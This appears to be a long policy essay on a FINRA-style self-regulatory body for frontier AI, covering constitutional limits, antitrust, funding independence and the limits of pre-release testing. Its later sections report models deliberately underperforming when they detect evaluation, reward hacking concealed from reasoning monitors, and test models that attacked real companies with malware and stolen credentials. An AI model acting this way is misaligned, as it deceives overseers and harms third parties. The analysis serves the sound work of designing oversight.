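Frazier thinks that making a FINRA for AI lawful could also make it slow. In his August 2026 paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, he accepts that there is a serious case for giving private experts regulatory authority. He writes in the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that the government has less expertise than the laboratories and that its procedures are too slow. Other countries might also accept an independent evaluator more readily than an American agency. But he warns that self-regulation has failed repeatedly and that its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

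The Cato Institute article argues that a private body with little supervision may be unlawful, but that if Congress adds approvals, hearings and appeals, the body will become more like the slow federal agency it was supposed to replace. According to the article, this happened in the securities industry, where the SEC gradually took control of what had been private regulation.

Frazier would therefore split the work between several private bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the threshold for review and a minimum standard for every evaluator. Private evaluators could develop tests and carry out audits, but an agency would have to make or promptly approve any decision to block a model, impose a penalty or force a company to disclose information.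 Congress would set deadlines for these reviews and decide whether a company could release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

His division between testing and coercion is persuasive and fits the Alpine ruling well. Dividing the tests by subject seems less useful, because the same jailbreak may unlock help with both hacking and biology, and deception isn't confined to one subject. Fenwick would have to give Alder 4 to several evaluators in the same 30 days and might get conflicting instructions for fixing it. Frazier also wants evaluators to compete, which could improve their tests but would reward the evaluators whose tests were easiest to pass. He acknowledges this danger and relies on CAISI's minimum standard to limit it. A single testing body with an agency above it would keep most of the legal advantage with less confusion.

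### The Council on Foreign Relations design

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, also want to divide the work, but by function and funding source. The people who define what counts as "safe" would receive no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

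This would make it harder for companies to use their funding to get a lenient definition of safety. But it requires reliable funding from elsewhere, and the article does not identify a source. Congress could provide the money, though the body would then depend on public budgets. Nguyen and colleagues also admit that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models on a large scale, so their chosen evaluators would have to learn quickly.

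They also recommend that a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence agencies use secret information about threats to improve the tests, but not write them. They say the body would need careful protection, because early access to every leading laboratory's models would make it an obvious target for spies. They want evaluators to have stable careers, with scholarships for people who agree to serve and rules on conflicts of interest, so that the best do not treat the job as a step towards working for the companies they test.

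Nguyen and colleagues would also certify a company's testing and monitoring processes instead of one version of a model, because models change after release. This would cover updates that Hassabis's pre-launch review could miss. The model itself would still need testing, since a company can follow a good process and still produce a dangerous model.

They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect money for studying effects on privacy and other rights. Allies would then have a reason to trust an American standard. But giving foreign governments votes on whether a US company may sell a product could bring a new constitutional challenge. It would be safer to let them help write the standards and leave individual decisions to American officials.

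### When competitors agree to slow down

The slowdown clause could bring the Frontier Labs into conflict with the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit what companies produce. If three laboratories agreed to hold back their best models for six months for safety reasons, the agreement could look much like a cartel, because customers would have to wait and none of the three would lose business to the others.

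In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a defence similar to the one the laboratories would make, that they were preventing a disaster. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, saying that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. It added that exempting dangerous goods and services from the Sherman Act would amount to repealing it.

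Shared safety tests carry less antitrust risk, because each company passes or fails separately and remains free to compete. They can still be a problem if competitors control them. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential building code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this conduct. Laboratories that sell access to closed models could face a similar lawsuit if they used their seats on the board to write tests that no open-weight model could pass.

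FINRA's position shows how a law could help protect an AI watchdog from antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas firms without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 2007 the Court blocked an antitrust suit against investment banks, partly because the SEC had authority over the conduct and was using it. An industry therefore gets more protection when an agency actively supervises it under a statute, and a voluntary AI body would have no such statute.

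The simplest solution would be for Congress to let the supervising agency order a slowdown, so that each laboratory would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. The law could also say what danger justifies an order, what information the companies may share and when the order ends. The Washington Examiner article proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it, partly so that it does not become "a cartel for the largest labs". That is a sensible precaution, because an AI body could start with only a handful of members, who could collude much more easily than FINRA's thousands of members.

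### A foreign model sold over the internet

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that Kahn says almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If testing were already compulsory and Moonshot sold Americans access to K3 through its website without the model having passed, a US court could fine the company. But the court might struggle to collect the money if Moonshot had no American office or bank account.

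The government would have more success with the businesses in between. Congress could forbid American app stores, payment companies and cloud providers to sell or host a model without a pass, and forbid other companies to use one at work. FINRA also benefits from firms' dependence on other businesses. In a Delaware lawsuit, two brokerages say that another firm stopped processing trades for one of them soon after FINRA published its accusations, before any hearing. According to Quinn Emanuel, the complaint describes other businesses that cut ties with the brokerages or their executives. If those allegations are true, they show how much pressure a regulator can apply through other companies, and why the accused should get a prompt hearing.

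A foreign company with an American subsidiary would be easier to regulate. In the Sixth Circuit case, FINRA could discipline the unregistered owner because he controlled a member firm. An AI law could likewise hold a subsidiary responsible for models that its foreign parent sells to Americans.

These measures would probably stop most large American companies from buying an uncleared model. They would be less effective against individuals, who could hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) and pay through a foreign account. Moonshot would lose American revenue, which might persuade it to submit the model. Kahn thinks a strict American standard could spread this way, much as other countries rely on the Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. But a rule about sales in the United States would not stop a criminal in a third country from using an uncleared model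 to attack an American hospital.

### An open-weight model that anyone can download

If Moonshot instead published a model's parameters on a foreign server, it would not need American customers, payments or cloud services. Congress could order American download sites to remove the files, but people could keep sharing copies directly with one another.

Large models still need expensive equipment, which gives a regulator some influence. Most people would have to rent a powerful server to run a one-terabyte model with 500 billion parameters, and cloud companies could refuse to host models without a pass. But users can compress each parameter from two bytes to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, which reduces the total to

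500 billion × 0.5 bytes = 250 gigabytes.

A small group could afford enough chips to run that at home or in an office. Cloud companies would also struggle to recognise a model that somebody had renamed and slightly altered.

Altered versions of a model would also be a problem for the law. Requiring new approval for every one would make thousands of researchers and hobbyists submit models that pose no new danger, but exempting them all would mean a company could get a safe version approved and let somebody else publish one without its safeguards. Congress could require a new review only for changes that add dangerous abilities or remove protections, but the people most likely to make such changes would be especially unlikely to report them.

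The law would be easiest to enforce against an American developer that had not yet published its model, because the government could fine the company or get a court order blocking the release. The developer might argue that publishing the parameters is protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for model parameters, because a person can learn much less from reading a file of several hundred billion numbers, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. Even if the government won, the rule would restrain American open-weight developers far more than foreign ones, whose models Americans could still download.

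## Could a watchdog paid for by the AI companies be independent?

AI companies could pay for a watchdog without controlling it if a law required them to pay and someone else set the amount. When Hassabis wrote the essay, he was running one of the companies that would probably pay. He proposes several safeguards against industry control, but none of them would stop a company from cutting off its funding after a bad test result.

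### Why Hassabis wants industry money

Hassabis expects the industry to pay because the Standards Body would need world-class staff and a lot of computing power. A government agency would struggle to match the salaries. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, while the standard federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000. At that rate, a hundred engineers would cost about $100 million a year, not including computing power.

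According to InternetUA, Hassabis told The Economist that the watchdog must be more than an industry organisation, but that an ordinary government department would act too slowly and lack the necessary resources. His first point is easy to accept, since a trade body answers to its members and would have trouble failing one of their models.

Thomas's second point is about how the government works now, and he accepts that Congress could in theory let an agency ignore the civil-service pay scale, charge the industry for its costs and skip the usual timetable for making rules. He doubts that it would, because it has repeatedly given these freedoms to self-regulatory organisations but has never given a government regulator all of them. Some agencies do have some of these freedoms, however, so a watchdog would not have to be private to be funded by the industry. The Office of the Comptroller of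 the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, but it is funded by fees from banks and sets its own pay.

### How money could buy influence

Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board. In the essay, he also proposes federal oversight and, eventually, held-out tests that the watchdog would write without the labs. These safeguards would work better against some kinds of influence than others.

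| How companies could gain influence | Example | Hassabis's safeguard | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening to withhold money | A lab cuts its contribution after its model fails. | None directly. Federal oversight would help if the agency could order companies to pay. | Whether companies can stop paying during the voluntary stage |
| Hiring the body's staff | A tester hopes to work for the lab whose model is under review. | None | Any limit on changing jobs |
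| Supplying expertise and computing power | Labs help to write the tests or lend the chips that run them. | Held-out tests | When the body will be able to write them |
| Shaping the rules | Labs argue for a passing standard that suits their own models. | An independent majority and federal oversight | Who chooses the independent members |

The hope of a better job can affect judgement without anyone offering a bribe. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated had inflated those companies' ratings before leaving, but not the ratings of the other companies they covered. AI testers would face a similar temptation, because few employers outside the leading labs could pay them as well.

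Some movement of staff between the labs and the watchdog would still be useful. Thomas wants companies to lend experts to the committees that draft the rules, so that the watchdog's knowledge stays up to date. Because these experts would return to companies whose models the watchdog tests, he would also have permanent staff who report to the board, and would keep the people who enforce the rules separate from those who design the tests. Nguyen and colleagues would accept help from company engineers only in building shared testing tools.

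Donations of computing power could also make the watchdog less independent. Google rents out computing power as well as training models, and if it donated chip time instead of cash, the watchdog might need Google's help to finish testing Google's models. It would be safer for companies to pay in cash and for the watchdog to buy computing power from several suppliers, although the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all develop AI models.

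Companies often influence the rules before the board votes on them. The chief strategy officer of Tribeca Softtech expects a FINRA-like body's standards to reflect the interests of the companies it regulates, because members' views tend to dominate working groups, 葉 reports. He would still rather have imperfect standards soon than perfect ones late.

The companies might prefer strict rules to lenient ones. In *Fear Itself*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, Wilkins (2026) warns that they can use safety "as a moat" to keep out competitors. A requirement that costs $50 million a year would barely affect Google, but it could put a startup out of business just after it had built its first Frontier-class model. Independent board members would therefore need to ask whether a strict rule prevents harm, as well as whether a loose one allows it.

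### Who would sit on the board

FINRA's board had 12 public governors and 10 industry governors in July 2026, according to Thomas. If the industry governors voted together, they would need only two public governors to win a majority. Thomas wants independent members of an AI body to outnumber industry members by two or three, which would leave a similarly thin margin. A larger margin would be safer, especially since only a handful of companies would need to coordinate the industry vote.

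The definition of "independent" matters as much as the number of seats. FINRA requires its public governors to have no material business relationship with an industry member. A similar rule could exclude some of the Turing Award winners Hassabis has in mind. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and Yann LeCun at Meta until 2025, and a famous professor may advise a lab or own shares in one. Thomas thinks the board needs people with sound judgement and experience overseeing companies that resist oversight, and that technical staff can supply most of the expertise.

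A member who starts out independent may not stay that way. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about FINRA that they call "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change and pull the board away from public priorities. Thomas would protect members from outside pressure by giving them staggered terms of more than four years and letting only the board remove them. This would make it harder for a president or an angry company to replace a difficult member, but also harder to remove one who had grown too close to the labs. Annual disclosure of members' shares and consulting work would help with the second problem.

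Thomas also suggests that each new independent member should need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. He wants members whom the whole industry respects, but this would let the companies veto anyone they expected to be strict. It would be better for the supervising agency or an outside committee to choose the independent members and let the companies comment on the candidates. However, if the president controlled most of the appointments, the body might legally become part of the government.

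A self-regulatory organisation may try to remove the safeguard of a public majority on its board, even after decades of operating with one. In November 2026, FINRA asked to replace its public majority with an industry one.

### FINRA's enforcement record

FINRA's critics have long accused it of going easy on the firms that fund it. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly said FINRA serves brokerages better than the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have also accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase.

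Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low. In his view, some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". For example, if obeying a rule cost a brokerage $20 million a year and breaking it brought a $10 million fine every two years, the brokerage would save $15 million a year by breaking the rule. To make compliance cheaper, FINRA would have to raise the fine above $40 million or catch the firm more often.

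The Standards Body would have a stronger penalty once testing became compulsory, because a lab could not sell a failed model in the United States. Bennett's complaint applies more to the rest of Hassabis's plan. A lab might decide that strong cybersecurity costs more than any penalty for neglecting it, and Hassabis proposes no such penalty.

SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, examined the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. FINRA labeled none that year, but SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, based on public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and links to brokers from expelled firms.

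Thirteen firms are only about 0.4% of FINRA's members, but a warning system that flags none is not much use to investors. Some of the 13 may have avoided the label legitimately, however, because FINRA's rules give a firm one chance to do so by cutting staff. Brokerages with links to expelled firms also tend to be small, so their fees matter little to FINRA. Caution or slow procedures could explain the result just as well as a wish to please the firms that fund it.

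Republicans and Democrats both criticised FINRA at a House hearing, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023). Ann Wagner, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, called it both too powerful and too timid. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied that it was reining in firms with long disciplinary histories and protecting older investors. In 2025 the Washington Examiner ran an article that called for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies, arguing that they were unaccountable private holders of government power. The Examiner later published an argument for an AI version of FINRA.

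*FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) defends FINRA as widely respected for protecting investors while allowing innovation, and credits self-regulation for the success of American capital markets compared with Europe's. Gruver is a retired partner of Goldman Sachs, one of the large Wall Street firms that FINRA regulates. His comparison with Europe is weak evidence, because the two economies differ in many other ways. He also leaves out the gaps in self-regulation, described in the Cato Institute article, that led Congress to strengthen the SEC in 1975.

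Public funding would not necessarily have made enforcement tougher. Congress sets the SEC's budget, yet the SEC failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme despite receiving six substantial complaints about him between 1992 and 2008. FINRA's record is a good reason to worry about weak enforcement, but it does not show how much of that weakness comes from industry money.

### Drug reviews and credit ratings

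Two other systems provide better evidence on that question. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new medicines since 1992, and fees now fund about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. The fee for a typical application with clinical data is more than $4 million. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot take the application to a rival American regulator.

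The FDA accepted review deadlines in return for the fees. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. This supports Hassabis's hope that industry funding can make a watchdog work faster.

It may also have led to some unsafe approvals. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared medicines that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The first group had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed the data. Still, the result is a warning for a body that would have at most 30 days to review a model, because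 testers who are running out of time may approve a product even if nobody has threatened their budget.

The fee law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. A single company cannot punish the agency for rejecting its drug, but the companies together can influence how fast the agency works and how it spends the fees.

Credit-rating agencies have a more direct conflict of interest. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Until the early 1970s, investors paid instead. Moody's began charging borrowers first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. To measure the effect of the change, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors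 paid S&P, but rose to match them after S&P began charging borrowers. The increase came in bonds for which S&P had more reason to please the borrower, such as those that were expected to bring higher fees.

The consequences became clear in the 2008 financial crisis. According to the US commission that investigated the crisis, Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and 83% of those securities later lost that rating.

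Nguyen and colleagues call this payment system the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The analogy fits a market of competing evaluators well, because a borrower unhappy with one rating agency could go to another. If every lab had to use a single Standards Body, the companies would be in much the same position as drug makers. Frazier's plan for several competing evaluators would recreate some of the rating agencies' problem unless the government assigned each model to an evaluator.

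### When one of five payers leaves

If five labs split an annual budget of $300 million equally, each would pay $60 million. One withdrawal would then remove 20% of the budget, enough to pay 60 engineers by Thomas's estimate. If the other four labs made up the loss, each would pay $75 million, 25% more than before, and another might decide to leave.

If FINRA's more than 3,200 member firms all paid equally, losing one would cost

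1 ÷ 3,200 ≈ 0.03% of the budget.

Actual fees depend partly on a firm's size, so the largest brokerages matter far more than this figure suggests. But a brokerage that left would have to give up most of its business, whereas an AI lab could leave a voluntary body and keep selling its models.

One federal regulator did depend on a single company for almost as large a share of its revenue as each lab would provide in this example. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, according to a US Senate investigation published in 2011. The agency's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank from 2004 to 2008, but the agency did little to make the bank fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the agency.

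The agency's leaders also believed in light regulation, so its funding doesn't explain everything. But the case is a bad sign for a watchdog funded by five companies, because the agency was a government regulator with compulsory fees, which should have made it more independent. Banks could leave it by switching to a charter under another regulator. A law that let AI companies choose between testing bodies could create the same pressure.

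### Ways to protect the budget

A compulsory levy would do the most to stop a lab from threatening to withhold its contribution. Thomas proposes charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If customers spent $300 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise the whole $300 million. Users of foreign and open-weight models on American servers would contribute too. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate, so that neither the industry nor the body could change the budget much. Google and Microsoft would still pay a large share and could lobby Congress over the rate, but neither could stop paying because it disliked a test result.

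Until Congress passed such a law, long contracts would be the best substitute. A five-year commitment protects the watchdog for most of its term, but the testers may become more lenient as renewal approaches. Companies could reduce that risk by signing contracts that end in different years. If five companies paid equal shares, no more than 20% of the budget would come up for renewal in any one year.

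An endowment would remove the need for renewals. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, a budget of $300 million would require

$300 million ÷ 0.04 = $7.5 billion.

That is a lot of money to give an organisation that has not yet shown its tests work, and if testing costs doubled, it would have to ask the companies for more. A smaller reserve of $300 million, one year's budget, makes more sense because it could replace a departing lab's $60 million a year for five years.

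Public money would free the body from the labs but expose it to politicians. Congress can cut an agency's budget after a controversial decision, and Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Kahn reports that the Trump administration had already replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. Nguyen and colleagues propose using a compulsory levy to fund testing and public money to fund the work of deciding what counts as safe. This would make the body less vulnerable to both the labs and politicians.

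None of these arrangements would stop a tester from hoping for a job at a lab. A cooling-off period could, by making staff wait a year or two before joining a company whose models they had tested. This would make recruitment harder unless the watchdog paid people while they waited. If ten engineers left each year, paying them all for a year would cost about $10 million, or a little over 3% of the example budget. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that keep people from taking a new job, so a reliable rule would probably need a federal law.

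### The case for a public tester

Some critics think that better funding rules would not be enough. Kahn reports that Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said "self-regulation is not viable" and would inevitably produce conflicts of interest. According to 葉, a Gartner analyst, presumably Henein, argued that companies have to put their shareholders first and that only outside regulation can balance shareholders' interests against the public's. This objection is strong against a trade body but less decisive against an organisation whose members must pay, whose board has an independent majority and whose decisions a federal agency can overrule.

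Graham Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, published by the Roosevelt Institute, that self-regulatory organisations could form part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Hassabis also wants government oversight, so he could accept much of this, but he would have to be clearer about which decisions the government should make.

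Supporters usually reply that a purely public tester would lack money and staff. Frazier, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, also doubts the government's expertise. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a proposal for a supervised self-regulatory organisation, adds that industry funding would let the watchdog pay market salaries and that every form of regulation risks capture, including the present one. Technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and a formal process would give the government and outsiders a defined role. Companies would surely keep lobbying, but the public could see some of what they asked for.

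This reply shows why a tester needs more money than Congress usually provides, but not why the tester has to be private. The FDA combines industry fees with public control. Britain's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so a government can recruit people capable of the work. An American agency funded by a compulsory levy and free to pay higher salaries would address most of Hassabis's practical objections. A private body might still be quicker to set up and somewhat better protected from the White House, but both advantages depend on strong public supervision to keep the companies from taking over.

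The labs' plans soon moved away from that supervision. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Less than two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned to launch without it. FINRA had to ask the SEC before changing its board, but companies that set up a body by themselves could write a charter that let them remove an independent majority without anyone's permission.

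## Could tests before release show that a model is dangerous?

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. Proving that a model lacks one is much harder, because somebody else might bring it out with better tools or a different prompt. Hassabis's plan depends mostly on the harder task, since the Standards Body would have to decide whether a model was safe enough to pass.

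### What each kind of test can establish

A capability test measures whether a model can do something, such as break into a copy of a bank's computer system. If the model writes an attack that works, it has that ability. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because the testers may have given it too little time or poor instructions, or it may have done badly on purpose. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of the same name, has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A capability test therefore establishes only the minimum a model can do, and its actual ability may be much greater.

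A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do, for example whether it lies to a user about a mistake. A single lie is weak evidence of a tendency, because any capable model can produce one. Testers therefore run many trials to estimate how often the model lies and in what circumstances.

The rate does not explain the behaviour. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, discussed this problem in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He doubts that current models are secretly pursuing long-term plans, and thinks they mostly seek rewards and good grades. But a model with a long-term goal could look the same in a test as one only gaming its score, and the two might behave very differently once customers use them.

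### No failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials of a model and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000.

If people use the model 10 million times a day, it could still fail about 3,000 of those times. Doubling the number of trials only halves the limit.

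| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

These are upper limits. The true number could be zero, and many failures would do little harm. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that customers will use the model much as the testers did. Ten thousand runs of one prompt reveal little about other prompts, and criminals will look for situations the testers missed.

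Failures this rare do happen. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had attacked real organisations. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six.

### Whether the tests can keep up

Hassabis wants to replace benchmarks as models master them, perhaps every quarter. The right interval depends on how fast models improve. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, measured this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, three-month-old tests are as outdated as six-month-old tests used to be.

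Testers can probably write harder questions quickly enough in some fields. Cybersecurity is the easiest, because programmers keep discovering new flaws and a tester can check whether an attack works. It is harder to notice that a whole kind of test is missing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which could make the reasoning less trustworthy. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. OpenAI had a similar surprise with the unreleased model that escaped its sandbox. Kahn reports that agents working on long tasks caused safety problems that the company's existing tests had missed. A quarterly update would help once someone had noticed such a gap, but that might be after the model's release.

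Benchmarks also work best for tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence from Anthropic concerns such tasks, so the estimate may not apply to messier work. Surveys can be even weaker evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

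### Models that attacked real companies during tests

A pre-release test is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way when customers use it. The best evidence on this comes from the attacks that Anthropic found in its test runs. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and published a detailed assessment in September.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional target's machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by a contractor, Irregular, had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was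 a real company, but assumed the attack was allowed because the company shared a name with the fictional target.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

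Anthropic simulated the incident to see whether newer models would do the same. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of trials, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took similar actions in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because it was, the result does not show how they would act against a real company. A test can overstate the danger if a model causes harm only in simulations, or understate it if a model avoids harm only when it detects a test.

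The comparison between models is more convincing than either percentage, because every model faced the same artificial setting. But Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and the company says how to design tests that represent real use is an open research problem. Hassabis's proposal would make a test of this kind a condition of sale, although nobody has solved that problem yet.

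### How far to trust written reasoning

Hassabis also wants models to write their reasoning in words that people can read. A 2025 OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, supports the idea. It describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during programming tasks and look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Reading the reasoning could catch far more reward hacking than watching only the model's actions and outputs. This is encouraging for a Standards Body, whose own tools may be weaker than the models it tests.

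Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on that reasoning reflecting what the model is doing, and training can weaken that connection. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

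The safety report, which Cheng quotes, gives more detail. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, so it was apparently cheating more while writing about it less. If that 26% is a fair measure of how often the model cheated, unmentioned cheating became about

1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1

times as common. In a comparable run after Google had removed the grader's view of the reasoning, the model discussed its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run that did not produce a released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

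Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Compulsory testing could push other companies to penalise it. If the Standards Body failed models whose reasoning mentioned deception, a developer could train its model to stop mentioning deception without stopping it from deceiving. The body might not be able to detect this in the finished model, so it would need to ban such training and inspect training records to enforce the ban. Hassabis's plan does not give it access to those records.

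Reasoning can mislead a monitor even without a training mistake like Google's. Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents and found that the ones reading the models' reasoning would have caught every case except the attack by Mythos 5, where the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that could block actions as they happened caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Testers would therefore be unwise to rely on reasoning alone, but it is still one of their best sources of evidence.

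### What happens outside the 30 days

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was inadequate for managing AI risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. One of the four models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The review Hassabis proposes would not cover a model like this.

Released models can also give a misleading impression of how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that the acceleration was clear once the internal models were included.

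Testers can examine internal models if companies cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave testers access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. A Standards Body could repeat this every few months, whether or not a launch is approaching.

The 30-day review would also miss abilities that a model gains after its release. Users can connect it to new tools, let it work for longer or run many copies at once, all without changing its parameters. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a one-hour test might have missed the attacks. Longer tests take far more computing power. If the Standards Body wanted 10,000 trials of 34 hours each during the 12 days set aside for the invented model Alder 4, it would need

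10,000 × 34 ÷ (12 × 24) ≈ 1,180

copies running at the same time. OpenAI's answer to the problem of long tasks, Kahn reports, includes monitoring an agent's behaviour across the whole task, because a series of apparently harmless steps can add up to something malicious. A company can do that after release only if the model runs on computers it controls.

Testing can itself cause harm. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do, as Anthropic had done in all four incidents. Government testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

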